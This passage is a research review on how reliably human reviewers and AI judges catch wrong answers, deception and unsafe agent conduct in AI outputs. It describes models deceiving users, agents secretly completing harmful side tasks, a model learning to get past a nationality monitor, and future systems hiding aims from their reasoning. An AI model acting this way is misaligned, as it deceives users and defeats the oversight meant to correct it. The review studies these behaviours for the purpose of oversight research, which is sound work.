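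This defence has some merit, because a hurried rater may well judge an argument without checking the source. But even a hurried rater can check the passage, as the reviewers in the human study could, while the reward model had no access to it. The defence also fits poorly with the paper's claim to have studied a standard RLHF process.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, and they think the risk is plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often, or how strongly, standard RLHF has this effect.

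On the question task, reviewers approved between 41% and 70% of the wrong answers, even though they had the passage, had some training and were paid for being right. Despite the bugs, this is evidence that polished arguments can persuade a hurried reviewer to accept a wrong answer, however the model came to write them.

### Checking facts, with and without help from AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied factual errors that arose in ordinary use. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. They recruited 475 people online to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and allowed them to search the web. They scored these judgments against the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

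| Who judged the sentences | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker, with people judging its least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The combined result used people's majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and the majority vote on 71.3%, so the combination got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured this gain, so it might be smaller on new ones.

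These percentages combine false approvals with false rejections, so they show who was right more often but not who was better at catching errors.

People's accuracy also depended on what the AI showed them. On the difficult sentences, people working alone were right 67.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement over working alone, because people did much better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Warnings that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent this.

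When people were given quotations but no verdict, they did better on the sentences where the AI's verdict would have been right (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and no worse on those where it would have been wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Perhaps the quotations helped people check a claim, a step they could more easily skip when given a verdict.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, individuals working alone had improved with practice from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and quotations no longer helped them significantly. Showing them the AI's quotations, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Some of the people who produced the 91.3% result had also taken part in earlier rounds, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

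### Missed errors in AI-written code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when a program runs, for example that a sorted list is as long as the original. Programmers use assertions to catch bugs, so a wrong one can hide a fault or raise a false alarm.

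The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, so asking them to recheck only the cases they felt unsure about would not solve the problem.

The value of such a review depends on how common errors are. If half of the assertions are wrong, about 41% of those the programmers approve will be wrong. If only 5% are wrong, about 3.5% of those they approve will be wrong, and they will also reject a quarter of the correct ones.

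Plain-English explanations did not reliably help, and poor ones cut the odds of an accurate judgement by about 42% while making the programmers more confident. An explanation is easier to read than the code, and a reviewer who finds it sensible may not go on to check the code.

Reviewers may also approve faulty code because they do not understand it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) tested how well beginning students understood AI-written programs, half of which contained bugs. The students succeeded in 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%) and did worse when the code was faulty. Even those who understood what the program was supposed to do usually failed. Some may have assumed that the code did what the instructions asked, which would lead them to the right result only when there was no bug.

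That study measured comprehension, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often people approve wrong code. Its participants were also beginners, while the reviewers in the Wen experiment had Python experience and could run the code. Those reviewers still approved 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF and 48% of those it wrote afterwards.

### Confident and fluent wording

To measure the effect of style, researchers need to vary the wording while keeping the content the same. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using AI-written explanations of moral judgements about everyday scenes, each shown as a picture with a short text. They left some explanations intact and inserted one kind of error into each of the others, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Because they had inserted the errors themselves, they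 knew where the errors were even if people might disagree about the moral verdicts.

Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They wrongly flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. The table compares their results with those of Kaufman's programmers and adds discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the published rates.

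| | False approvals | False rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: missing step | 61% | 16% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Park and colleagues: invented detail | 34% | 16% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Park and colleagues: contradiction | 31% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Kaufman: incorrect assertion | 51% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In every row, reviewers leaned towards approval, much as people judging possible lies lean towards belief. But they could tell sound explanations from contradictory ones far better than most people can tell truths from lies. Reviewers could find contradictions by comparing statements in the written text.

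Participants overlooked 61% of missing steps, perhaps because there was nothing on the page to notice. Some may also have seen the gap but not considered it a "factual or logical error". Omissions matter because they were the most common kind of error the researchers found in explanations from six AI models.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers a possible reason for these misses. It describes evaluators who skimmed fluent, well-organised AI answers for relevant words and filled in gaps or resolved contradictions themselves. A reader who supplies a missing step may not notice that the model left it out. This is an interpretation of how the evaluators worked, and it does not show how much fluency contributed to the misses.

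Park and colleagues tested the effect of confident wording more directly by changing only a few words, such as "likely" to "definitely". The odds that a participant would report an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. If 60% of readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, about 48% would report it when the wording was confident.

That estimate pools sound and flawed explanations, so it does not show whether confident wording made errors harder to see or made readers less willing to report them. Less willingness to report errors would reduce false rejections as well as increase false approvals. Confident wording did not change how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

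Participants who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report an error. The researchers suggest that agreeing may have discouraged participants from checking the reasoning, but finding an error may also have made them less likely to agree.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied on answers containing expressions of certainty 65% of the time, on average across several languages. The researchers multiplied such reliance rates by how often each model was overconfident to estimate how often people would rely on a wrong, confidently worded answer. The estimates were nearly 10% of the time for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

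These are predictions, not observed false approvals. They assume that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, so the true risk would be lower if readers recognise some of the errors. The comparison still shows why trusting confident wording can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, because the reader depends on the model being confident only when it is right.

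## Can reviewers recognise deception and unsafe conduct in AI transcripts?

Reviewers often have nothing to check an AI transcript against, whereas they can check an answer about a story against the story itself. The transcript may record a conversation or the steps of an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. The reviewer has to decide whether the model was misleading its user or doing something it should not have done, even though every line may look reasonable.

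To score reviewers, researchers need transcripts whose correct label they know independently of any reviewer's opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 306 such transcripts and asked people to answer yes or no to the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" Tossing a coin would score 50% on average.

### Where the transcripts came from

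The transcripts came from three earlier projects. In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posed as a helpful tutor while trying to get the user to do something risky, such as click a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant defended the wrong answer to a factual question. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent did routine office work while secretly pursuing a harmful task. The table shows how the researchers decided which transcripts were deceptive and which were harmless controls.

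| Set | Deceptive transcripts | Control transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64, in which the user did what the assistant secretly wanted | 36, which kept the first three turns of a real conversation and continued with text from a model that had no hidden goal |
| Web of Lies | 67, in which the user gave up the right answer or became much less confident in it | 33 conversations with an honest assistant |
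| SHADE-Arena | 71, in which the agent completed both the routine and the harmful task | 35, in which the agent completed only the routine task |

In Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, a transcript counted as deceptive only if the deception had worked on the original user. This excluded failed attempts, so these transcripts are probably harder to judge than a random sample of deceptive conversations. But the controls in Hidden Agenda may have made that set easier, because only the deceptive conversations had a reason to include an odd link or some code to run, and a reviewer could do well by looking for those.

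The SHADE-Arena labels are the most doubtful because they depended only on whether the agent completed the harmful task. An agent that tried and failed would count as harmless, and a reviewer who noticed the attempt and answered "suspicious" would be marked wrong. The camera study of street violence had the same weakness.

Xu and colleagues recruited 420 reviewers online from a pool of people with experience of checking AI outputs. Reviewers did not need expertise in security or deception. They worked on questions about reading, science and general knowledge as well as the deception transcripts. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the results for people working "unassisted" may include some help from AI.

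Reviewers did not see the model's instructions or its written reasoning. Xu and colleagues removed the reasoning because it made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. The results therefore apply to reviewers who see only what a model said and did.

### How accurate the reviewers were

The researchers used 40% of the transcripts to tune their methods for combining human and AI answers, and reported accuracy on the other 60%. That left 60 transcripts from Hidden Agenda, 60 from Web of Lies and 64 from SHADE-Arena, each with answers from three reviewers. They compared the reviewers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using its most common answer from 20 attempts at each transcript. The last column shows what a person would score on the full set by answering "suspicious" every time.

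| Set | One reviewer | Majority of three reviewers | GPT-5-mini | Always "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 67% |

On Hidden Agenda, reviewers were clearly more accurate than they would have been by calling every transcript suspicious. On Web of Lies, they beat that baseline by about six percentage points, a small margin for a set of 60 transcripts. On SHADE-Arena, both the reviewers and GPT-5-mini were less accurate than the baseline.

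Xu and colleagues report only the percentage correct, but the known mix of transcripts limits what the sensitivity and specificity could have been. If the tested transcripts had the same mix as the full sets, the figures must lie within these ranges:

| Set | Possible sensitivity | Possible specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 65–100% | 38–100% |
| Web of Lies | 60–100% | 19–100% |
| SHADE-Arena | 16–65% | 0–100% |

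Reviewers therefore caught at least three-fifths of the deceptive conversations in Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, but they could also have wrongly suspected many honest ones, given the published figures. If they were equally good at recognising deceptive and honest conversations, their d′ was about 1.5 on Hidden Agenda and 1.2 on Web of Lies.

That is far better than the 0.24 that people average when judging human lies, but the tasks were different. Reviewers of a Web of Lies transcript could look up the disputed fact and see that the assistant was defending a wrong answer, while observers in lie-detection experiments had nothing to check a statement against. The result may reflect reviewers' ability to check facts more than their ability to sense dishonesty.

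#### Why the SHADE-Arena score fell below 50%

The reviewers' accuracy of 43.8% could reflect a strong tendency to answer "not suspicious", combined with little or no ability to distinguish deceptive transcripts from the others. About two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called a random 32% of them suspicious, without reading any, would also score about 44%. A score below 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewers were drawn to the wrong answer.

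Given the figures, if reviewers were even slightly better than chance at telling harmful transcripts from controls, they must have caught fewer than a third of the harmful ones. Otherwise, they were at least as likely to suspect a control as a harmful transcript. This second possibility is less strange than it sounds because of how the researchers labelled the transcripts, since an agent that fumbles a harmful task may look more suspicious than one that completes it smoothly.

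With only 64 transcripts, the true accuracy could be 50% or slightly more. It is very unlikely to be as high as 67%, the score a reviewer would get by suspecting every transcript.

SHADE-Arena gives reason not to generalise from the other two sets. In a conversation, the deception must be in the text the user reads, but an agent's harmful act may be one ordinary-looking step among many, so a reviewer has to compare each step with what the user asked for.

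#### Three reviewers instead of one

A majority vote among three reviewers improved accuracy on Hidden Agenda by 5.5 percentage points, made no difference on Web of Lies and slightly lowered accuracy on SHADE-Arena. If the reviewers had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have scored about 87% on Hidden Agenda and 82% on Web of Lies. It actually scored 83.3% and 73.3%, which suggests that reviewers tended to misjudge the same transcripts. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would therefore help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

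### Do people catch what an AI model misses?

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether people and AI make different mistakes, because combining the two could then work better than using either alone. They regard deception as a particularly promising area for such combinations. On Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch attempts to manipulate the user that GPT-5-mini missed, while GPT-5-mini detected disguised links and other technical threats that people missed. On SHADE-Arena, people noticed conduct that resembled familiar kinds of fraud, and the model detected harmful steps hidden in routine operations.

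Across the three sets, GPT-5-mini misjudged 49 of the 184 transcripts, and the majority of reviewers judged 28 of those 49 correctly. Xu and colleagues count these 28 as an opportunity for people to correct the model. But the question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have corrected about half of the 49. On SHADE-Arena, the reviewers corrected 14 of 27, which is also about half.

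The patterns the researchers found by reading the transcripts may still be real. On Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, reviewers corrected 14 of the model's 22 errors, slightly more than coin flips would be expected to correct. But 22 errors are too few to show whether people contribute special insight or just answer differently from the model.

The reviewers and the model disagreed on 38 of the 64 SHADE-Arena transcripts, or about 60%. If both had been as accurate as they were but made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on about half. They may have had opposite biases, with the model quick to flag transcripts as suspicious and the reviewers reluctant to. Those biases would cause frequent disagreement even if neither could tell the transcripts apart.

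Even if people notice different things from the model, someone has to know when to trust them over it. Xu and colleagues tried to use the model's confidence for this, sending transcripts to people when it was low. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but on the three deception sets its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (the area under the ROC curve was about 0.5). Combining the model's answers with those of unassisted reviewers in this way was no more accurate than using the model alone on any of the three sets.

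### What happened when AI helped the reviewers

The researchers also tested two kinds of assistance, using new groups of 46 and 59 people and questions for which the model's confidence was lowest. Only 17 of the 122 test questions were deception transcripts: seven from Hidden Agenda, six from SHADE-Arena and four from Web of Lies.

#### Showing two likely answers

In one condition, reviewers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Across all question types, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The table shows that the gain was larger where the model was right.

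| | Questions | People alone | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model was wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain of 17.4 points was statistically significant and the gain of 5.3 points was not. Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewers relied too heavily on the model. Reviewers adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones. They also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

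The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than this suggests. The 12-point difference between the two gains could be due to chance, judging by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. People also did no worse on average when the model was wrong, although its suggestions misled them on some questions. In the earlier fact-checking study, led by Rishub Jain, who also directed this project, a wrong AI verdict clearly made people less accurate. The safest reading of both studies is that showing people an AI's answer helps much more when the answer is right, and may or may not do harm when it is wrong.

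For deception alone, the figures are very thin. Three people judged each of the 17 transcripts, making 51 judgements in each condition.

| Set | Transcripts | Right, people alone | Right, shown two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Total | 17 | 26 of 51 (51%) | 35 of 51 (69%) |

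GPT-5-mini on its own judged 14 of the 17 transcripts correctly (82%), even though the researchers had chosen these transcripts because the model was uncertain about them. The assisted reviewers would therefore have been more accurate if they had always adopted the model's answer.

It is also unclear whether the assistance made people better at telling deceptive transcripts from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues looked at the cases where a correct suggestion changed the majority's verdict from wrong to right. In all the deception cases among these, the assistant in the transcript really was deceptive, and the suggestion led reviewers to reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed. The help may therefore have just made reviewers more likely to judge any transcript deceptive.

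#### Splitting the task into parts

In the other condition, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and answered those where its confidence was high. A person answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that required several separate facts. On deception, the final answer was wrong for all 17 transcripts.

Random answers would have got about half of them right. Xu and colleagues found that the score was zero because the model had broken the subject of the conversation into smaller questions, instead of breaking down the question about the conversation. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, a tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

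People had almost no chance to correct this. The model passed them only 4% of the smaller questions about Hidden Agenda and 2% of those about SHADE-Arena, because it was confident about gardening and office work. The zero therefore results from a failure of the method and does not measure how well people detect deception. It does show how an AI assistant can control a review by choosing what the reviewer looks at. Xu and colleagues suggest highlighting suspicious passages in the full transcript instead, but they have not tested this.

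### What makes an output deceptive?

The SHADE-Arena labels were doubtful because they depended on whether the harmful task was completed. A deeper problem, described by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, is that calling a model's output deceptive requires a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to do. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something, so a model that says something false by mistake is not deceiving anyone in this sense.

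Volunteers in experiments on human lying know when they are lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give three reasons why researchers cannot assume the same of a language model.

Misleading behaviour may be a reflex or a learned habit. A stick insect fools birds without intending anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs the toilet. But a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. One way to tell the difference is to change the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

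In an AI example from the paper, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may simply have picked up a habit of criticising certain people. The summary would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not tell which was true from reading it.

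**The model may be playing a part.** Most AI assistants are trained to be honest, so researchers often have to elicit deception with a fictional scene or instructions that encourage it. A model that lies in such a scene may be trying to mislead someone or may be following what it takes to be a request for fiction.

**The prompt may change what the model believes.** After reading a prompt full of false information, a model may contradict what it said in an ordinary conversation. If the prompt persuaded it, both statements were honest, even though the contradiction looks like lying.

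These questions apply to all three sets used by Xu and colleagues, because researchers had told the models to pursue a hidden or dishonest goal. On the strictest reading of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, the 202 deceptive transcripts may contain no strategic deception.

How much this matters depends on the reviewer's purpose. A user who clicks a malicious link is harmed just as much if the tutor was only playing a part, so a reviewer who stops the conversation is still useful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that simpler kinds of deception can do harm, but they think developers can often measure and correct these from behaviour alone. They worry about a future system that understands it is being tested and deliberately hides its aims. Reviewers who do well on transcripts of models following orders may not do well against such a system.

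Studies of unsafe conduct can have firmer ground truth than studies of deception, provided they score what the AI agent did. A record can show that an agent sent money to the wrong account, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to conceal the transfer.

#### Ways round the problem

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds and expect each to help only partly. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, which removes the need to establish intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. They could also collect examples of deception from ordinary use, or train models to deceive and study them.

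Another option is to read the model's written reasoning. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Deception* with AI agents that competed for contracts and revised their strategies after losing. When the agents reflected on how to win next time, one explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of cases. An explicit decision is better evidence of intent than a false claim, which could be a mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think labels based on written reasoning are sound for current models but may become unreliable in future. A model that could deceive people might also leave its plans out of its written reasoning.

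### When human judgement is the standard

Xu and colleagues could score people because their labels did not depend on reviewers. Other projects use human judgement as the standard and score an AI judge against it. This is a reasonable way to test whether an AI can replace human reviewers, but it cannot show whether the reviewers were right.

The largest example is a test of AI agents by government bodies from several countries and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving either fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Human annotators and two AI judges read the record of each task and marked it as a pass or a fail. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%.

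Every disagreement counted as an error by the AI judge, so the comparison could not have shown people to be the worse evaluators. The report still cites the results as support for the common view that AI models are worse evaluators than people. The figures would be the same if the annotators had been wrong in half of the disputed cases. They do show that the judges, the annotators or both made many mistakes. Where a judge and the annotators disagreed on 36% of tasks, their average accuracy cannot have been higher than 82%.

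In some of the disputed cases, the human annotators were clearly right. For example, the AI judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Other disputes were about what should count as a fail, which skill at reading transcripts cannot settle. When some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators marked this as a fail because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

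The annotators also disagreed. One might see harm in a record where another saw none, and some preferred to answer "not applicable" when others would choose pass or fail. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. For some kinds of task, an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools, so annotators who disagreed about "pass" or "fail" were not always disagreeing about safety.

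Seah and colleagues put the AI verdicts on a separate sheet to try to keep the human labels independent, after annotators in an earlier round had raised the problem. This was sensible, because annotators who see an AI's verdict first may be more likely to agree with it.

#### High agreement in studies of deception

Studies of deception often report much closer agreement. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a neutral version and one that gave the model a reason to deceive, such as a threat or a reward. An AI judge decided whether each response was deceptive. To check the judge, 20 volunteers labelled 100 cases, five to a case, and the judge's verdict matched their combined verdict in 97% of them.

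The researchers say this validates the judge, and it does show that the judge can stand in for a panel of volunteers, at least on cases like these. But most of the disagreements involved information that the model had left out, and in those cases the AI judge was more likely than the volunteers to report deception. Either the judge was oversensitive or the volunteers missed something, and comparing the two cannot show which. Reviewers of AI explanations overlooked missing steps more often than any other kind of error, so it would be unwise to assume that the volunteers were right.

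Even a small error rate matters when deception is rare. In the neutral version of the longer tasks, the judge classed 1.5% of the responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as deceptive. That is smaller than the 3% of cases on which the judge and the volunteers disagreed, so the judge may have misclassified some or all of these responses. The rate rose to 48% when the model had a reason to deceive, an increase too large for errors of a few per cent to explain.

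*DECEPEVAL* has an advantage over studies that rely on opinion alone, because it tells the model the relevant facts. If the model is told that a file does not exist and then reports downloading it, the report is false whatever reviewers think. Ying and colleagues could make a similar check, because they gave each bidding agent a private profile listing what it could really do. Researchers in both studies could have scored human reviewers against these facts, but they used people to check the AI judge instead. Ying and colleagues report "high consistency" between the human reviewers and the AI judge.

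### How long a proper review takes

People take a long time to read transcripts, which is one reason for using AI judges. Reviewers in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues earned £15 an hour and completed an average of 18 questions in about 53 minutes, or about three minutes each. A coloured border warned them when they had spent more than ten minutes on a question. The average covers every type of question, so they may have spent longer on the deception transcripts. Still, anyone paid to get through a list of questions has little reason to check every step of a long transcript.

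Some records are far longer than others. In *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AI models worked through 14 linked business tasks while a second model supervised them. The supervisor could ask for up to three attempts at each task, so a full record could contain 42 attempts, each with feedback. If each attempt took three minutes to read, one person would need about two hours for a full record and up to 460 hours for all 220 records (11 models, tested 20 times each). The researchers used an AI auditor instead and checked it against human evaluations.

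Reviewers who read only part of a transcript save time but may miss deception that builds up slowly. In several cases, a model departed slightly from the rules at first and later made up information to hide this. One model kept citing its sources incorrectly after repeated warnings and then claimed to have learned from them. A reviewer who read only that claim would have no reason to doubt it.

To test whether a longer view helps, Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor either the single step after each unexpected event or the whole record up to that point. With the whole record, it flagged 7.1% more cases as deceptive, including some omissions that only became apparent several turns later. The researchers conclude that short reviews miss deception. This is plausible, but nobody had independently established which cases were deceptive, so some of the additional cases may be false alarms.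 An auditor with more text also has more chances to find something that looks wrong.

The comparison also involved an AI auditor, which does not get tired. A person who reads a record for two hours may have forgotten the start by the end, and may be paying less attention by then. Giving human reviewers more of the record could therefore help them less than it helps an AI.

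## Do the error patterns found with people apply to reviewers of AI outputs?

Researchers have tested human observers for far longer than they have tested reviewers of AI models, and some of the older results apply to the review of AI better than others. Here, an error pattern is "measured" if researchers have scored reviewers against a ground truth and found it, "plausible" if there is only indirect evidence or a good argument for it, and "unsupported" if the evidence gives no reason to expect it or points the other way.

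### People do not all make the same errors

Anyone who predicts that reviewers will make "the same mistakes as people" has to say which people. The table compares three groups of observers with one group of reviewers, using rates from the studies described earlier.

| Judgement | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' lies (average of many studies) | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 0.18 | "truth" |
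| Cannabis use (police in the Marcotte trial) | 81% | 49% | 0.90 | −0.43 | "impaired" |
| BAC above 0.08% (emergency doctors in Mahler's study) | 96% | 68% | 1.3 | −1.1 | "intoxicated" |
| Wrong AI-written assertions (Kaufman's programmers) | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 | "correct" |

The police officers discriminated far better than the people judging lies, and they leaned towards the accusation instead of away from it.

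These d′ values are approximate because they come from averaged rates. If two observers both have a d′ of 1, but one is very reluctant to say "lie" (c = 1) and the other very ready to (c = −1), their average hit rate is 62% and their average false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Averaging may be why the lie-detection figure of 0.20 is slightly lower than the average d′ of 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. Their standardised effect of 0.40 is a different quantity from d′.

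Response bias seems to depend heavily on the situation. Emergency doctors and police at checkpoints are biased in opposite directions when they judge drunkenness, and their mistakes have different consequences. To predict reviewers' bias, we should therefore start with what happens to them when they reject good work or approve bad work.

### Truth bias: measured for answers and code

Kaufman's programmers and the people who checked explanations for Park and colleagues both leaned towards approval. Figures from everyday use fit this pattern but are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

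That figure alone does not prove bias, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some requests. But they may reject a plan because they want something else, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they notice danger.

Reviewers' leaning towards approval may also have a different cause from truth bias. People hesitate to call someone a liar partly because it is a serious accusation. Nobody is offended when a programmer rejects a command, but the work stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

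Reviewers checking transcripts for deception may plausibly lean towards answering "honest", but this is not established. Xu and colleagues published only the percentage of correct answers, which cannot show whether their reviewers leaned towards "honest" or "deceptive".

### Missed rare cases: measured, though rarity may not be the cause

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated classifier, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

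The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who keep watch for long periods show a similar decline. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster throughout.

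Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) cannot be calculated directly. If they wrongly rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. They would then have distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones about as well as the officers in the cannabis trial recognised THC, but with a far stronger bias towards approval than anyone in the table above showed in either direction.

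Anthropic used the study to support a decision to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. But many users do not seem especially careful. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission requests or turned them off for shell commands.

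The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

These results do not show how much rarity contributed to the misses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic did not test whether people would have caught more if such commands had been common. The low-prevalence effect, haste and the low stakes are all plausible parts of the explanation.

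#### What rarity does to a reviewer's flags

When deceptive outputs are rare, a reviewer's flags are also less likely to be correct, even if the reviewer stays just as attentive. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, 1% of them deceptive, and its reviewers perform exactly like the average person judging lies.

| | Deceptive (100) | Honest (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 47 | 3,861 |
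| Reviewer passes it | 53 | 6,039 |

Only 1.2% of the 3,908 flagged transcripts would be deceptive, barely more than in a random sample of all transcripts. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 39% to about 0.5% for half of the flags to be correct, if reviewers still caught the same share of deceptive transcripts.

Reviewers who kept finding honest transcripts would probably start to want stronger evidence before flagging one. If they kept the same d′ but wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest transcripts, they would raise 297 false alarms, few enough for the company to follow up, but would catch only about five of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

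This case is hypothetical, and reviewers may do much better than lie judges. In the most favourable of Xu and colleagues' three sets, individual reviewers were right 78% of the time. If they recognised 78% of both the deceptive and the honest transcripts, they would catch 78 of the 100 deceptive ones here, but about 97% of their flags would still be wrong. Even a fairly good reviewer's flags would need a further check before anyone acted on them.

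### Weak cues: unsupported as a general claim

In research on human lies, observers seem to weigh the cues sensibly, but liars give off too few useful ones. A game played at an Italian science festival suggests that AI deception can present the opposite problem, where useful cues are available but observers weigh them poorly.

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) had visitors question two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as a security breach at a university. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Visitors could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose which one to switch off.

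Players chose the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, where guessing would average 50%. Choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one statement alone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 54% that people average on human lies. On a common scale, d′, the players scored about 0.24, the same as the average for human lies.

The deceptive chatbot still worded its answers differently from the truthful one. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one. It also asked the player three times as many questions and gave slightly shorter answers. A statistical formula based on these signs and the use of ellipses picked the right chatbot in 75.6% of games. Choosing the one that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8%.

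The players thus had useful cues but apparently made little use of them. Comparing them with the formula is somewhat unfair, because researchers fitted it to hundreds of games with known answers, while players typically started with none. The cues also come from one model with one set of instructions, and they could disappear with different material, as often happens with human lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which detection was barely better than chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends but nearly 80% accurate for real trials.

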